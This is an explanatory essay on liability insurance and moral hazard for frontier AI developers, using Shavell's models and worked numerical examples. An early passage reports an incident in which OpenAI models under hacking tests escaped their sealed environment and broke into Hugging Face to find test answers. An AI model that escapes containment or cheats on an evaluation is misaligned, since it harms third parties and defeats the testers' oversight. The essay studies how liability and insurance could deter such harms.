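# Liability insurance and deterrence when AI developers' safety effort is unobservable

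## What does liability insurance have to do with how carefully AI is developed?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Under liability insurance, a business pays a yearly fee, the premium, and the insurance company pays the injured party if there is a claim. Frontier developers are the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their models can hurt people who never dealt with these companies. A developer that expects to pay for such harm has a financial reason to prevent it. Insurance weakens that reason unless the insurer finds a way to restore it.

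In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a sealed environment and with their safety guardrails switched off. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the models found an unknown flaw in the software containing them, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. By September, OpenAI had not agreed. Accident law (tort law, to lawyers) has to settle who owes what in cases like this, where no contract does.

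Accident law has two main rules. Under negligence, whoever causes harm pays only if they took less precaution than a court requires, a level called the standard of care. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's containment fell short of what a reasonable developer would have built. Under strict liability, it would have to show, roughly, that OpenAI's models did the damage. British law uses both rules. CSIS, drawing on a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, notes that a person injured by an AI system in the UK must usually prove negligence, against a standard of care that the industry has not yet settled. It contrasts this with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for cars in self-driving mode.

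The liability rule changes what a developer gains from being careful. Under negligence, a developer has good reason to meet the standard of care but little reason to exceed it, since it owes nothing once it meets the standard. Under strict liability, a developer owes damages for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it still has reason to take more care after reaching that standard.

### What an insurer promises and what it charges

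A liability policy requires the insurer to pay the developer's damages, settlements and usually legal fees, up to a stated limit. The developer normally pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and the policy lists exclusions, which are kinds of claim the insurer will not pay. Any loss below the deductible, above the limit or within an exclusion is called retained loss, and the developer pays it from its own assets. Insurance is called partial cover if it leaves the developer with any retained loss, and full cover if it doesn't.

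The insurer sets the yearly premium at *pL* + *c*, where *p* is its estimate of the chance of a claim that year, *L* is its estimate of the average claim, and *c* covers its own costs and a margin for profit and uncertainty. If a developer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of owing $200 million, expected claims are $2 million a year. Adding $600,000 for costs and margin brings the premium to $2.6 million. Safeguards that halved the chance of an accident would cut expected claims to $1 million, but the premium would fall only if the insurer knew about the safeguards and believed they worked. Otherwise, the insurer would keep the saving from safeguards the developer paid for.

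Insurers have poor estimates of both *p* and *L* for AI. CSIS's list of losses includes the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada and the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. A chatbot's mistake and a dispute over training data are different perils that an actuary would price separately, but an insurer selling general cover to a developer would have to price both.

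If premiums don't depend on a developer's conduct, insurance leads to moral hazard, meaning the developer takes less care because someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that the size of this effect depends mainly on the policy limit, because the more the insurer covers, the less the policyholder has left to lose. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover, and argues for a larger role for insurers.) Even a well-meaning manager may be affected, because insurance reduces the expected liability costs they weigh when choosing between another month of testing and an earlier launch.

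Trout's list of insurers' defences includes leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, through deductibles and copayments. Insurers can also set each premium by the individual policyholder's risk, monitor conduct during the policy, attach safety conditions to cover or refuse it, offer coaching, and investigate after a loss so they can deny the claim if the policyholder broke the terms. For AI, it matters a great deal that deductibles and copayments work even when the insurer knows nothing about the policyholder, while almost everything else on the list depends on the insurer observing something.

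### Care, activity level, and what a contract can use

How much an insurer can observe depends on the kind of conduct. Economists distinguish care, the precautions someone takes while doing a risky thing, from activity level, how much of the risky thing they do. In Trout's example of driving, care is caution per mile and activity level is the number of miles. For a frontier AI developer, testing before release whether a model will help a stranger build a weapon is care, while serving the model to a hundred million people instead of ten thousand is a higher activity level. Holding back a model that looks unsafe counts as care, although it also keeps the number of users down. Trout judges care harder for an insurer to assess than activity level. That seems right for AI as well, since a company's accounts show its user numbers and revenue but not the quality of its safety tests.

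A second distinction is between observable and contractible conduct. Conduct is observable if the insurer can see it, before or after a loss. It is contractible if the insurer can also prove it well enough for a premium or a condition of cover to depend on it. Suppose an insurer's expert spends a week at a developer and becomes convinced that the testing team is rushed and that managers overrule it. The insurer has observed poor care, but a clause cancelling cover "if testing is rushed" would be nearly useless, because the two sides would disagree about whether it had happened and a judge would have little evidence to go on. A clause could instead require the developer to run a named test before each release and file the dated results with an outside auditor. That conduct is contractible, but it reflects much less of what the expert saw.

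### Present cover for frontier developers

No insurer sells a standard policy for the harms of frontier AI. A developer has ordinary business policies, written mostly for other risks, and three of them might cover a claim. Technology errors and omissions insurance pays when a customer loses money because a product or service failed. Commercial general liability insurance pays for bodily injury and damage to physical property. Cyber insurance covers breaches of security and privacy. Existing policies fit AI risks poorly. Aon, an insurance broker, mapped 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance. In the version that CSIS reproduces, coverage is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. The available coverage is mostly for familiar harms with AI as a new cause, such as injury from a defective product, a privacy breach or a discriminatory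 hiring decision.

The Hugging Face break-in is also a poor fit for existing insurance policies. After the break-in, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their cyber and errors and omissions policies define "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

Much of the existing cover for AI is unintentional. Insurers call it silent cover, meaning that a policy covers AI claims because it does not mention AI. Insurers did not charge for this risk. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with help from Anthropic and OpenAI researchers, estimated that silent cover accounts for over nine tenths of what insurers could lose on AI agents. Because insurers have not priced the risk under silent cover, they have not rewarded anyone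 for reducing it.

Since 2025 insurers have been closing the gap by excluding AI from the policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, wrote a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, filed a broader one barring claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that clause, a retailer would lose cover for its chatbot, and a company whose only product is AI would lose nearly all its cover. In 2026 more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions, and in April The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests from the subsidiaries of large insurers. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

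The 80 percent figure measures permission to exclude AI, which insurers may not use. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude generative AI but told CSIS's sources that it had no current plans to do so. By November, though, Lucas (2026) was warning insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most of their clients had not checked.

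A few insurers are instead offering AI coverage. Since 2024, AXA XL has sold an addition to its cyber policy for companies that build or run their own generative models, covering tampered training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Armilla, a specialist, offers limits of up to $25 million per policyholder, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. These limits are useful for a business that uses AI, but they would cover only a small fraction of the liability of a company facing claims in the billions.

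Little public information exists about what insurance frontier developers have bought, and much of it comes from one Financial Times article of October 2025. OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, though Semafor notes that accounts of the amount differed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also held traditional business insurance, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the same article. The $300 million is half of one percent of the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors by then, and it would cover only a small part of what a very large claim could cost the company.

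Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The parent puts capital into the captive, pays it premiums and makes claims on it after a loss. The captive may pass some of the risk on to reinsurers, outside companies that insure insurers. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". Unless reinsurers take a share, the loss stays inside the corporate group, so the parent keeps most of its financial reason to be careful, and there is no outside insurer with money at stake who might ask to see the safety work.

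Contracts shift liability between developers and customers before any insurer is involved. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to indemnify customers, meaning they bear the cost if someone sues a customer over the model's output. A cap in a customer contract does not bind a third party like Hugging Face.

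### What Anthropic told investors

The most recent first-hand evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. American securities law requires such companies to disclose their risks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that a severe AI incident could expose it to liability, and that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Anthropic also wrote that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

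The prospectus also discloses indemnities, which are promises by the company to cover certain losses of others, with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that the cost of directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives against claims over how they run the company, is rising.

Lawyers write these passages to protect the company from later complaints that it hid a risk, so they lean towards the worst case, and a warning that cover "may not" suffice doesn't show how much cover the company has. The copyright settlement is firmer evidence. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors at least $1.5 billion plus interest over its downloading of millions of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025).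 Sellers reports that insurance did not pay the whole amount, and EconoFact found it unclear how much the company was paying directly. So a frontier developer has already faced a liability that its insurers did not fully cover. But the claim concerned how the company gathered its training data, so it reveals little about how an insurer would treat a failure of safety testing.

The prospectus also describes the business risks of taking care. Anthropic says that it may delay, restrict or abandon a release if evaluations or monitoring show that a model needs more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. The developer bears any such harm immediately, whether or not the release would have caused an accident.

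### Why the insurer's view of safety work matters

Some people want insurers to do much more than they do now. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, on the model of nuclear power. He expects insurers' scrutiny to push developers to invest in safety. Trout favours a narrower requirement covering catastrophic risks, which developers could not meet with a pure captive. Fire insurance offers some precedent, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but its owner doesn't benefit from their safety and so spends too little on fireproofing. A company that insures most of the street benefits when any house protects the others, so it has reason to press every owner to do more.

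That company can send someone to inspect the walls, but much of a frontier developer's care is harder to observe, such as researchers' attention, the difficulty of a test, or a manager's willingness to postpone a launch. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, counts insurers' poor knowledge of their customers among the main reasons generative AI fails the usual tests of insurability. The economist Steven Shavell showed that full cover can preserve the incentive to take care when the premium depends on the care the insurer observes. If the insurer cannot see the safety work, it cannot tie the premium to that work, and full cover may weaken the developer's reason to do it.

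## When does full cover leave the incentive to take care intact?

Long before economists modelled the problem, people feared that liability insurance would make its buyers careless. French companies began to insure against driving accidents in the 1820s. Parsons's *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* (2003) reports that they faced attempts to suppress their policies until a senior tribunal declared such contracts valid in 1845. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance. Yet by 1990 insurers were paying over 90 percent of the money that American accident victims received through tort law, and the law's ability to deter had not obviously broken down.

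Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, found that the effect of insurance on a policyholder's incentives depends largely on what the insurer knows. He restated the argument in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), with the example of a precaution that costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 percent to 7 percent.

### How much care is worth paying for

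The precaution lowers expected harm from $10,000 (10 percent of $100,000) to $7,000. Spending $1,000 to prevent $3,000 of expected harm benefits society as a whole, whoever pays, and Shavell calls such a precaution cost-justified.

Most safety work isn't a single yes-or-no purchase, since a developer can always run one more evaluation. So let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The chance falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. The total cost to society is the care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and it is lowest where

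−*p*′(*x*)*h* = 1.

Here *p*′(*x*) is the change in the chance of an accident from one more dollar of care. It is negative, so the left-hand side is the expected harm that the dollar prevents. Another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm when care is below the optimal level, and less when care is above it. Some accidents still happen at the optimal level, because preventing them would cost more than it saved.

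### When the insurer sees care, and when it doesn't

Under strict liability, an uninsured company pays for its own care and also pays damages of *h* whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so it has reason to choose the optimal level of care. It also carries the risk of a very large bill. Shavell assumes that injurers are risk averse, meaning they would pay to swap an uncertain loss for a certain one of the same average size, and so they want insurance. (A company with no such aversion doesn't need cover. A frontier developer may be close to indifferent about a claim for a few hundred dollars, but hardly about one for billions.)

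Suppose the insurer can see *x* and sets the premium at *p*(*x*)*h*, the expected claims at that level of care. A company with full cover then chooses the same care as before, because its total cost is still *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, with a certain premium replacing an uncertain loss. In Shavell's example, the premium is $10,000 without the precaution and $7,000 with it, so the buyer spends $1,000 to save $3,000.

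If the insurer cannot see *x*, it charges a fixed premium. Spending on care then brings the buyer no financial return, because it doesn't lower the premium and the insurer pays for any accident. In the example, the buyer pays $10,000 in total without the precaution and $11,000 with it.

The insurer knows that buyers of full cover have no financial reason to take the precaution, so it prices the policy for a 10 percent risk. The buyer pays $10,000, while a buyer whose care the insurer could see would pay $8,000 for the precaution and the premium together. The buyer would promise to take the precaution in return for a lower premium, but once the premium is fixed, breaking that promise would save $1,000. Shavell expects buyers in this position to prefer partial cover.

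The same thing happens when care is a matter of degree. The developer in the earlier example has a 1 in 100 chance each year of owing $200 million. Suppose, for illustration, that spending *x* million dollars a year on safeguards lowers that chance to 1/(1 + 2*x*) percent.

| Yearly spending on care | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Care plus premium, if the premium follows care | Care plus premium, if the premium is fixed at $2 million |
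|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $2.00m | $2.00m | $2.00m |
| $0.25m | 0.67% | $1.33m | $1.58m | $2.25m |
| $0.5m | 0.5% | $1.00m | $1.50m | $2.50m |
| $1m | 0.33% | $0.67m | $1.67m | $3.00m |
| $2m | 0.2% | $0.40m | $2.40m | $4.00m |

If the premium depends on how much care the developer takes, the developer's cheapest choice is to spend $500,000 on care, which is also the best choice for society, but the cheapest choice under a fixed premium is to spend nothing.

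Shavell adds, however, that even a fully insured company has some reason to be careful, because insurers usually deal with a policyholder for years and can raise the premium after a claim. This helps a lot with car accidents but very little with rare disasters. The developer in the table would cause an accident about once a century with no safeguards and about once every two centuries with $500,000 of safeguards, so an insurer would need a very long claims record to tell whether the developer had paid for them.

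Businesses that use AI currently seem closer to the case of hidden care. CSIS reports that insurers cannot see which models their policyholders run or whether those policyholders have the controls they claim.

### Checking only after an accident

An insurer does not always need to inspect policyholders in advance. In a footnote to the 2000 article, Shavell notes that it can write a required level of care into the policy, then refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder fell short. He credits the result to his paper *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979).

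In the running example, full cover on these terms costs $7,000, because only buyers who took the precaution can collect. With the $1,000 precaution, such a buyer pays $8,000 in total. A buyer who skips the precaution saves $1,000 but cannot collect, so it faces a 10 percent chance of paying $100,000 itself. The insurer also saves on inspections, since it investigates only policyholders who have accidents, about 7 in every 100.

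The threat of refusal can work even if investigators miss most breaches. If they catch half of them, skipping the precaution exposes the buyer to $5,000 of expected losses to save $1,000. Skipping it would save money on average only if investigators missed more than nine breaches in ten, and a risk-averse buyer would take the precaution at even lower detection rates. This makes the after-the-fact version of Shavell's result attractive for AI, where an insurer may find it easier to reconstruct one failed release than to monitor every release as it happens.

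But the investigator needs evidence of what the policyholder did before the accident. In *Moral hazard*, Arnott and Stiglitz describe an insurer that can observe only the accident. Because the insurer cannot make payment depend on precautions, the policyholder will normally take too few. The accident itself is poor evidence of carelessness. In Shavell's example, 7 in 100 careful policyholders have an accident, compared with 10 in 100 careless ones.

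A frontier developer leaves records, such as dated test results and messages about whether to launch, but it holds nearly all of them. An insurer could make access to them a condition of cover. Hugging Face had no such advantage when it asked OpenAI for the log of OpenAI's agents. But a log of what the agents did would not show how much effort had gone into containing them. To judge that, the insurer would need the developer's records of designing and testing the containment, if the developer had kept them.

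The insurer must also investigate honestly, although it saves money whenever it finds a breach. If careful developers expect wrongful refusals, they are paying for full cover but getting less. Courts can correct this only if the policy states clearly what the developer had to do. Checking after a loss gives the insurer more time to observe care, but that care must still be something a contract can specify and a court can verify. If the insurer rightly refuses a claim that the developer cannot afford to pay, the victim goes unpaid.

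### Why nobody buys cover for deliberate carelessness under negligence

Insurance plays a different part under negligence, because the court examines the injurer's care.

If courts set the standard of care at the optimal level and measure everyone's conduct correctly, a company has no reason to buy insurance instead of taking care. In Shavell's example, the standard requires the $1,000 precaution, and an uninsured company takes it because otherwise it faces a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 liability. Anyone who wanted insurance in order to skip the precaution would be planning to be negligent, so the insurer would have to charge $10,000, and no one would pay that to avoid spending $1,000. The insurer can set this price without inspecting the buyer.

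Taken literally, this argument implies that nobody would buy liability insurance under negligence, since a company that meets the standard owes nothing. Shavell acknowledges that people do buy it. He explains that courts sometimes misjudge care, a driver may sneeze and swerve, and employees may do things their employer tried to prevent. He therefore expects policies to cover lapses but exclude deliberate choices, such as "a considered corporate policy decision not to obey a safety regulation". Such a policy for an AI developer would pay if an engineer misconfigured a test environment, but not if executives skipped a required evaluation to meet a launch date. A careful developer would lose no coverage it needs, because its executives control whether they skip the evaluation.

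*The Reasonable Person Negligence Standard and Liability Insurance* shows that some companies may still find it cheaper to be negligent and insured when courts hold everyone to one standard but the cost of care varies. If the precaution cost one company $12,000 instead of $1,000, that company would do better to buy the $10,000 policy. This may not be bad for society, because the precaution would cost the company $12,000 and prevent only $3,000 of harm.

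A more serious limit for frontier AI is that a court can enforce only the care it can observe. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts cannot measure this, so the standard of care omits it, and negligence gives drivers no reason to check more often. Strict liability does, because drivers pay for the accidents they cause even when a court cannot observe how careful they were. Courts may also be unable to observe how hard researchers try to make a model misbehave before its release. If so, negligence would do little to encourage that effort. Strict liability would encourage it, but full cover at a fixed premium would remove the incentive.

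### The assumptions behind the result

Under strict liability, Shavell finds that fully insured injurers take the optimal level of care if insurers can observe their care, victims always sue, damages equal the harm, and injurers have enough assets to pay. He also assumes that competing insurers charge fair premiums, equal to expected claims. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, adds that the 1982 analysis treats insurance as free to provide and considers only precautions that make harm less likely, not those that make it less severe.

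The restriction to likelihood matters little here. Being able to shut down a misbehaving model within a minute may make a developer's incidents smaller without making them less frequent, and an insurer that saw this could lower the premium just as it would for fewer incidents.

Premiums are not fair in Shavell's sense. Franzoni puts administrative expenses at 30 to 40 percent of the premium in most insurance markets. These expenses make cover less attractive. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability can harm the people it is meant to protect if it raises insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth. But the expenses don't weaken the incentive to take visible care. If the insurer adds 30 percent to expected claims, Shavell's precaution saves the buyer $3,900 in premiums instead of $3,000.

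A much bigger problem for AI is that the insurer has to know the function *p*(*x*) as well as the value of *x*. It may watch a developer run excellent tests without knowing how much they lower the chance of an accident. If it credits Shavell's precaution with only a fifth of its true effect, the premium falls by only $600, so the buyer won't spend $1,000 on the precaution. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that a model's measured rate of false answers changes with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business context, and that underwriters lack a validated link between such scores and the frequency of losses.

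Insurers have struggled even with much older risks. In 1999, according to Parsons, the British insurer Eagle Star had claims of about £115 for every £100 of premiums on its cover for employers' liability to injured workers, before counting its own expenses. He attributes many of liability insurers' difficulties to inaccurate pricing, which occurs partly because claims can arrive years after a policy is sold. However, an insurer that charges everyone too little can still preserve the incentive to take care if it gives careful customers the right discount.

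The assumption that victims always sue is also doubtful for frontier AI. Shavell mentions environmental cases in which nobody can identify the polluter, and losses too small to justify the legal costs. Someone who loses money to a scam may never learn that a model wrote the messages, let alone whose model it was. If only one victim in four recovered damages, the $1,000 precaution would reduce expected liability by $750, and even an insurer that could observe all of the developer's safety effort would have no reason to offer a larger discount.

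Damages may also fall short of the harm. Shavell would let companies insure fully against liability for deaths, so if deterrence requires damages of $5 million for a death, they could buy $5 million of cover. But he accepts that courts may award too little for deaths and other losses that are hard to express in money. A large developer has enough assets to pay for most ordinary accidents. But Anthropic has warned investors that a severe incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, which suggests that no developer could pay for the worst accidents.

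### Whether less care is a loss to society

Shavell concludes that, if his assumptions hold, the state should not intervene in the insurance market, even when insurers cannot observe care. This seems odd, because accidents are more common when insurers cannot observe care. In his example, a buyer who takes full cover and skips the precaution has a 10 percent chance of an accident instead of 7 percent.

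Shavell's reason is that victims receive full compensation for every accident, so they are indifferent to how many happen. The buyer pays for the additional accidents through a higher premium, which it accepts because it values the protection from risk. There is therefore no externality, meaning no cost to anyone outside the contract. Shavell also shows that a government could not improve on this outcome if it were also unable to observe care. A ban on insurance would lead to more care, but it would make injurers worse off without making victims better off.

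This argument depends on victims being fully compensated. Suppose they recover only $40,000 of each $100,000 they lose. The extra 3 percentage points of risk then add $1,800 to their average uncompensated loss, and neither the buyer nor the insurer has a financial reason to consider that loss. Deaths are also a problem because, as Shavell concedes, people are not indifferent to being killed, however well the law sets the damages. He replies that the state can set liability high enough to deter, which is reasonable for a car crash but much less so for a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

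When liability is too weak, Shavell does see a case for regulating insurance, but the right regulation depends on whether insurers can observe care. If they can, requiring full cover leads even a company with few assets to take optimal care, as long as it cannot escape being sued. This fits LawAI's finding that insurance often reduces harm where policyholders already had too little reason to be careful. If insurers cannot observe care, requiring full cover removes whatever reason the company had to take it, and forbidding cover may be better. Yoshua Bengio's proposal to require AI developers to carry liability insurance could therefore increase or reduce care, depending on how much of their safety work insurers can observe and price, and on how much of each loss the policy leaves with the developer.

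## Does partial cover restore the incentive?

An insurer that cannot see how careful a buyer is can still sell a policy that pays only part of a loss. Suppose the buyer in Shavell's example insures $60,000 of the possible $100,000 liability and bears the other $40,000. The $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, which cuts the buyer's expected loss by 3 percent of $40,000, or $1,200. That is more than the precaution costs, so the buyer takes it. The insurer can work this out from the size of the policy, without inspecting anything, so it prices the cover for a 7 percent risk and charges $4,200. Full cover would cost $10,000, because a fully insured buyer would skip the precaution and the risk would be 10 percent.

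The $4,200 policy also pays out less, so the lower premium alone doesn't make it the better choice. Shavell compares the two by expected utility, which averages how much the buyer values each possible outcome, weighted by its chance. His buyer starts with $150,000 and values any amount of wealth at its square root, so a lost dollar hurts more when the buyer is poorer. Full cover leaves $140,000 whatever happens, for a utility of 374.16. Partial cover leaves $144,800 if there is no accident and $104,800 if there is one, so its expected utility is

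0.93 × √144,800 + 0.07 × √104,800 = 376.55.

The buyer therefore prefers partial cover, by the equivalent of about $1,790 in cash. If the insurer could see the precaution, the buyer could have full cover, take the precaution and keep $142,000 for certain, which is only about $210 better than partial cover. In this example, partial cover recovers nearly all of what the buyer would otherwise lose because the insurer cannot see the precaution.

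But the buyer has to retain enough of the loss. A risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about average cost, takes the precaution if it retains at least $33,333, because 3 percent of that is $1,000. A risk-averse buyer would take it with slightly less at stake. If the buyer retains too little, it skips the precaution and the insurer has to price for a 10 percent risk. The insurer also needs to know about any other cover the buyer has. A buyer who insured the remaining $40,000 elsewhere would have no reason to take the precaution, and the first insurer's premium would be too low.

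### Why care usually stays too low

Shavell's model treats precaution as all or nothing, which makes partial cover look more effective than it is. When care is a matter of degree, the buyer weighs each extra dollar of care against the reduction in its own expected loss and ignores the reduction in the insurer's. If *r* is the retained loss, the buyer stops spending where −*p*′(*x*)*r* = 1. Because *r* is smaller than the whole harm *h*, the buyer spends too little on care.

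For the developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of owing $200 million, the best spending on safeguards was $500,000 a year, which lowered the chance of an accident to 0.5 percent. If it retained half of the loss, it would spend about $207,000, and the chance would be 0.71 percent. If it retained $50 million or less, it would spend nothing, just as it would under full cover.

Shavell finds the same pattern under fairly general conditions. Injurers buy partial cover, take some care but less than the optimal amount, and bear some risk they would rather have insured. Some cost-justified precautions are worthwhile to an injurer only if it retains so much risk that it would rather buy a larger policy and skip them altogether.

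Ordinary deductibles may do little to restore the incentive. Trout reports that the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz regard a deductible as the absence of insurance. He replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behaviour, but the experiment he cites concerned health insurance, where patients share the cost of frequent, fairly small bills. With a $1 million deductible, halving a 1 percent annual chance of an accident would save the developer $5,000 a year on average, too little to justify spending $500,000 on safeguards.

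### Why large firms buy cover that ignores their care

A risk-neutral firm with plenty of assets has little to gain from such insurance. In Shavell's example, the firm's average cost without insurance is $8,000: $1,000 for the precaution and $7,000 for expected liability. With the $60,000 policy it is also $8,000: $4,200 for the premium, $1,000 for the precaution and $2,800 for expected retained loss. With full cover it is $10,000. If insurers' expenses take up 30 percent of the premium, the low end of Franzoni's range, the premium for the $60,000 policy rises to $6,000 and the firm's average cost to $9,800.

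Large firms buy liability insurance anyway. Trout, who treats firms as typically risk-neutral, says this is partly because insurers also handle claims and advise on preventing losses, and may do both more efficiently than the firm could. He also describes general liability and cyber policies as "practically a prerequisite" for AI developers that want to sell to large businesses. A firm that is risk-neutral about ordinary losses may still want protection from a claim that could bankrupt it.

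A developer's reason for buying insurance affects how much care it takes. A developer that buys insurance to satisfy customers needs only as much as they ask for, which leaves it bearing most of a large loss. One that buys insurance to survive a disaster wants the highest limit it can get, which creates the most moral hazard.

### When the injurer cannot pay

Partial cover gives the buyer a reason to take care by leaving it to pay part of any loss, so the buyer must have the money to pay that part. Suppose an uninsured injurer in Shavell's example has only $20,000. The precaution still prevents $3,000 of expected harm, but it saves the injurer only 3 percent of $20,000, or $600, so the injurer doesn't spend $1,000 on it. Such an injurer, which economists call judgment-proof, also has little reason to buy full cover, because $8,000 of the $10,000 premium would pay for liability it couldn't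 pay itself.

Governments often respond by making insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains why this improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they cannot. He considers someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to that person. If the law requires $500,000 of cover and the insurer bases the premium on the person's level of care, the same reduction also saves $500 in premiums.

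To see why hidden care changes the result, let *y* be the injurer's assets, *h* the harm, *c* the cover and *π* the premium. An accident costs an uninsured injurer the smaller of its assets and the harm, min(*y*, *h*). With cover, the accident costs the injurer min(*y* − *π*, *h* − *c*), which is less, so it has less reason to prevent the accident.

Insurance weakens care in two ways. The familiar one is that the insurer pays part of the bill. Someone with $200,000 who owes $100,000 pays only $20,000 if insurance pays the other $80,000. But if that person owes $1 million and has $500,000 of cover, the accident takes everything they have with or without insurance. In that case the premium weakens care, because a $30,000 premium leaves the person with only $170,000 to lose. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard.

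Premium-related moral hazard can change whether an injurer takes a precaution. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costs 2.49 and lowers the chance of a harm of 100 from 15 percent to 10 percent. An injurer with assets of 50 takes it, because it reduces the injurer's expected loss by 5 percent of 50, or 2.50. When the law makes that injurer buy about 40 of cover, the premium reduces its remaining assets to about 46. The precaution then saves only about 2.32, so the injurer no longer takes it. Shavell chose these numbers to make the decision very close, and the effect would usually be small when the premium is a small share of the injurer's assets.

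Shavell concludes that, when insurers cannot observe care, it may be better to require a minimum level of assets than to require insurance. An asset requirement keeps out companies with little to lose and does not change the incentives of the others. But it may also keep out a small company whose work is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause.

### A worked case for a frontier developer

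Consider a developer with $20 billion in assets that can spend $30 million a year on a precaution, such as a larger team to test its models before release. The precaution lowers the yearly chance of an accident causing $50 billion of harm by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth its cost to society. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

The developer can lose at most $20 billion, so it gains only $20 million a year from the precaution and has no financial reason to spend $30 million on it. If it buys $5 billion of cover at a fixed premium, its gain is still about $20 million, because a $50 billion claim would bankrupt it anyway. Even if the cover cost $500 million a year, leaving the developer with less to lose, premium-related moral hazard would reduce the gain only to $19.5 million.

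The result is very different for smaller accidents. The table shows what a 0.1-point reduction in the chance of an accident is worth for four sizes of harm, ignoring the effect of the premium on the developer's assets.

| Harm | Yearly value to society | Developer's gain, uninsured | Developer's gain, $5bn cover at a fixed premium | Developer's gain, $5bn cover priced by care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
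| $3bn | $3m | $3m | $0 | $3m |
| $10bn | $10m | $10m | $5m | $10m |
| $22bn | $22m | $20m | $17m | $22m |
| $50bn | $50m | $20m | $20m | $25m |

For a $3 billion accident, cover at a fixed premium removes the whole incentive. An uninsured developer would pay up to $3 million a year for a precaution that made this accident 0.1 percentage points less likely, while an insured one would pay nothing. For a $10 billion accident, the insurance halves the incentive. Once the harm exceeds the developer's assets and cover combined, which total $25 billion here, the cover has almost no effect on care. Such cover therefore weakens care mainly for losses within the policy limit or not far above it. Liability would otherwise have worked best for these losses, because the developer could have paid them itself.

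Basing the premium on the developer's care fully restores the incentive for every harm up to $25 billion. For the $50 billion accident, it raises the developer's gain from taking the precaution by only $5 million, to $25 million, which is less than the precaution's $30 million cost. The developer would need $10 billion of cover, all priced this way, before it had reason to take the precaution.

No amount of cover at a fixed premium would help. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the underlying point with the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, the company has no financial reason to worry about causing even more harm. The article proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. They couldn't make a bankrupt company pay more, so they would have to apply to smaller incidents that the company survives.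 Shavell notes that American law may not allow insurance against punitive damages. If so, the developer would have to pay them itself, which would preserve its incentive even with full cover for ordinary damages.

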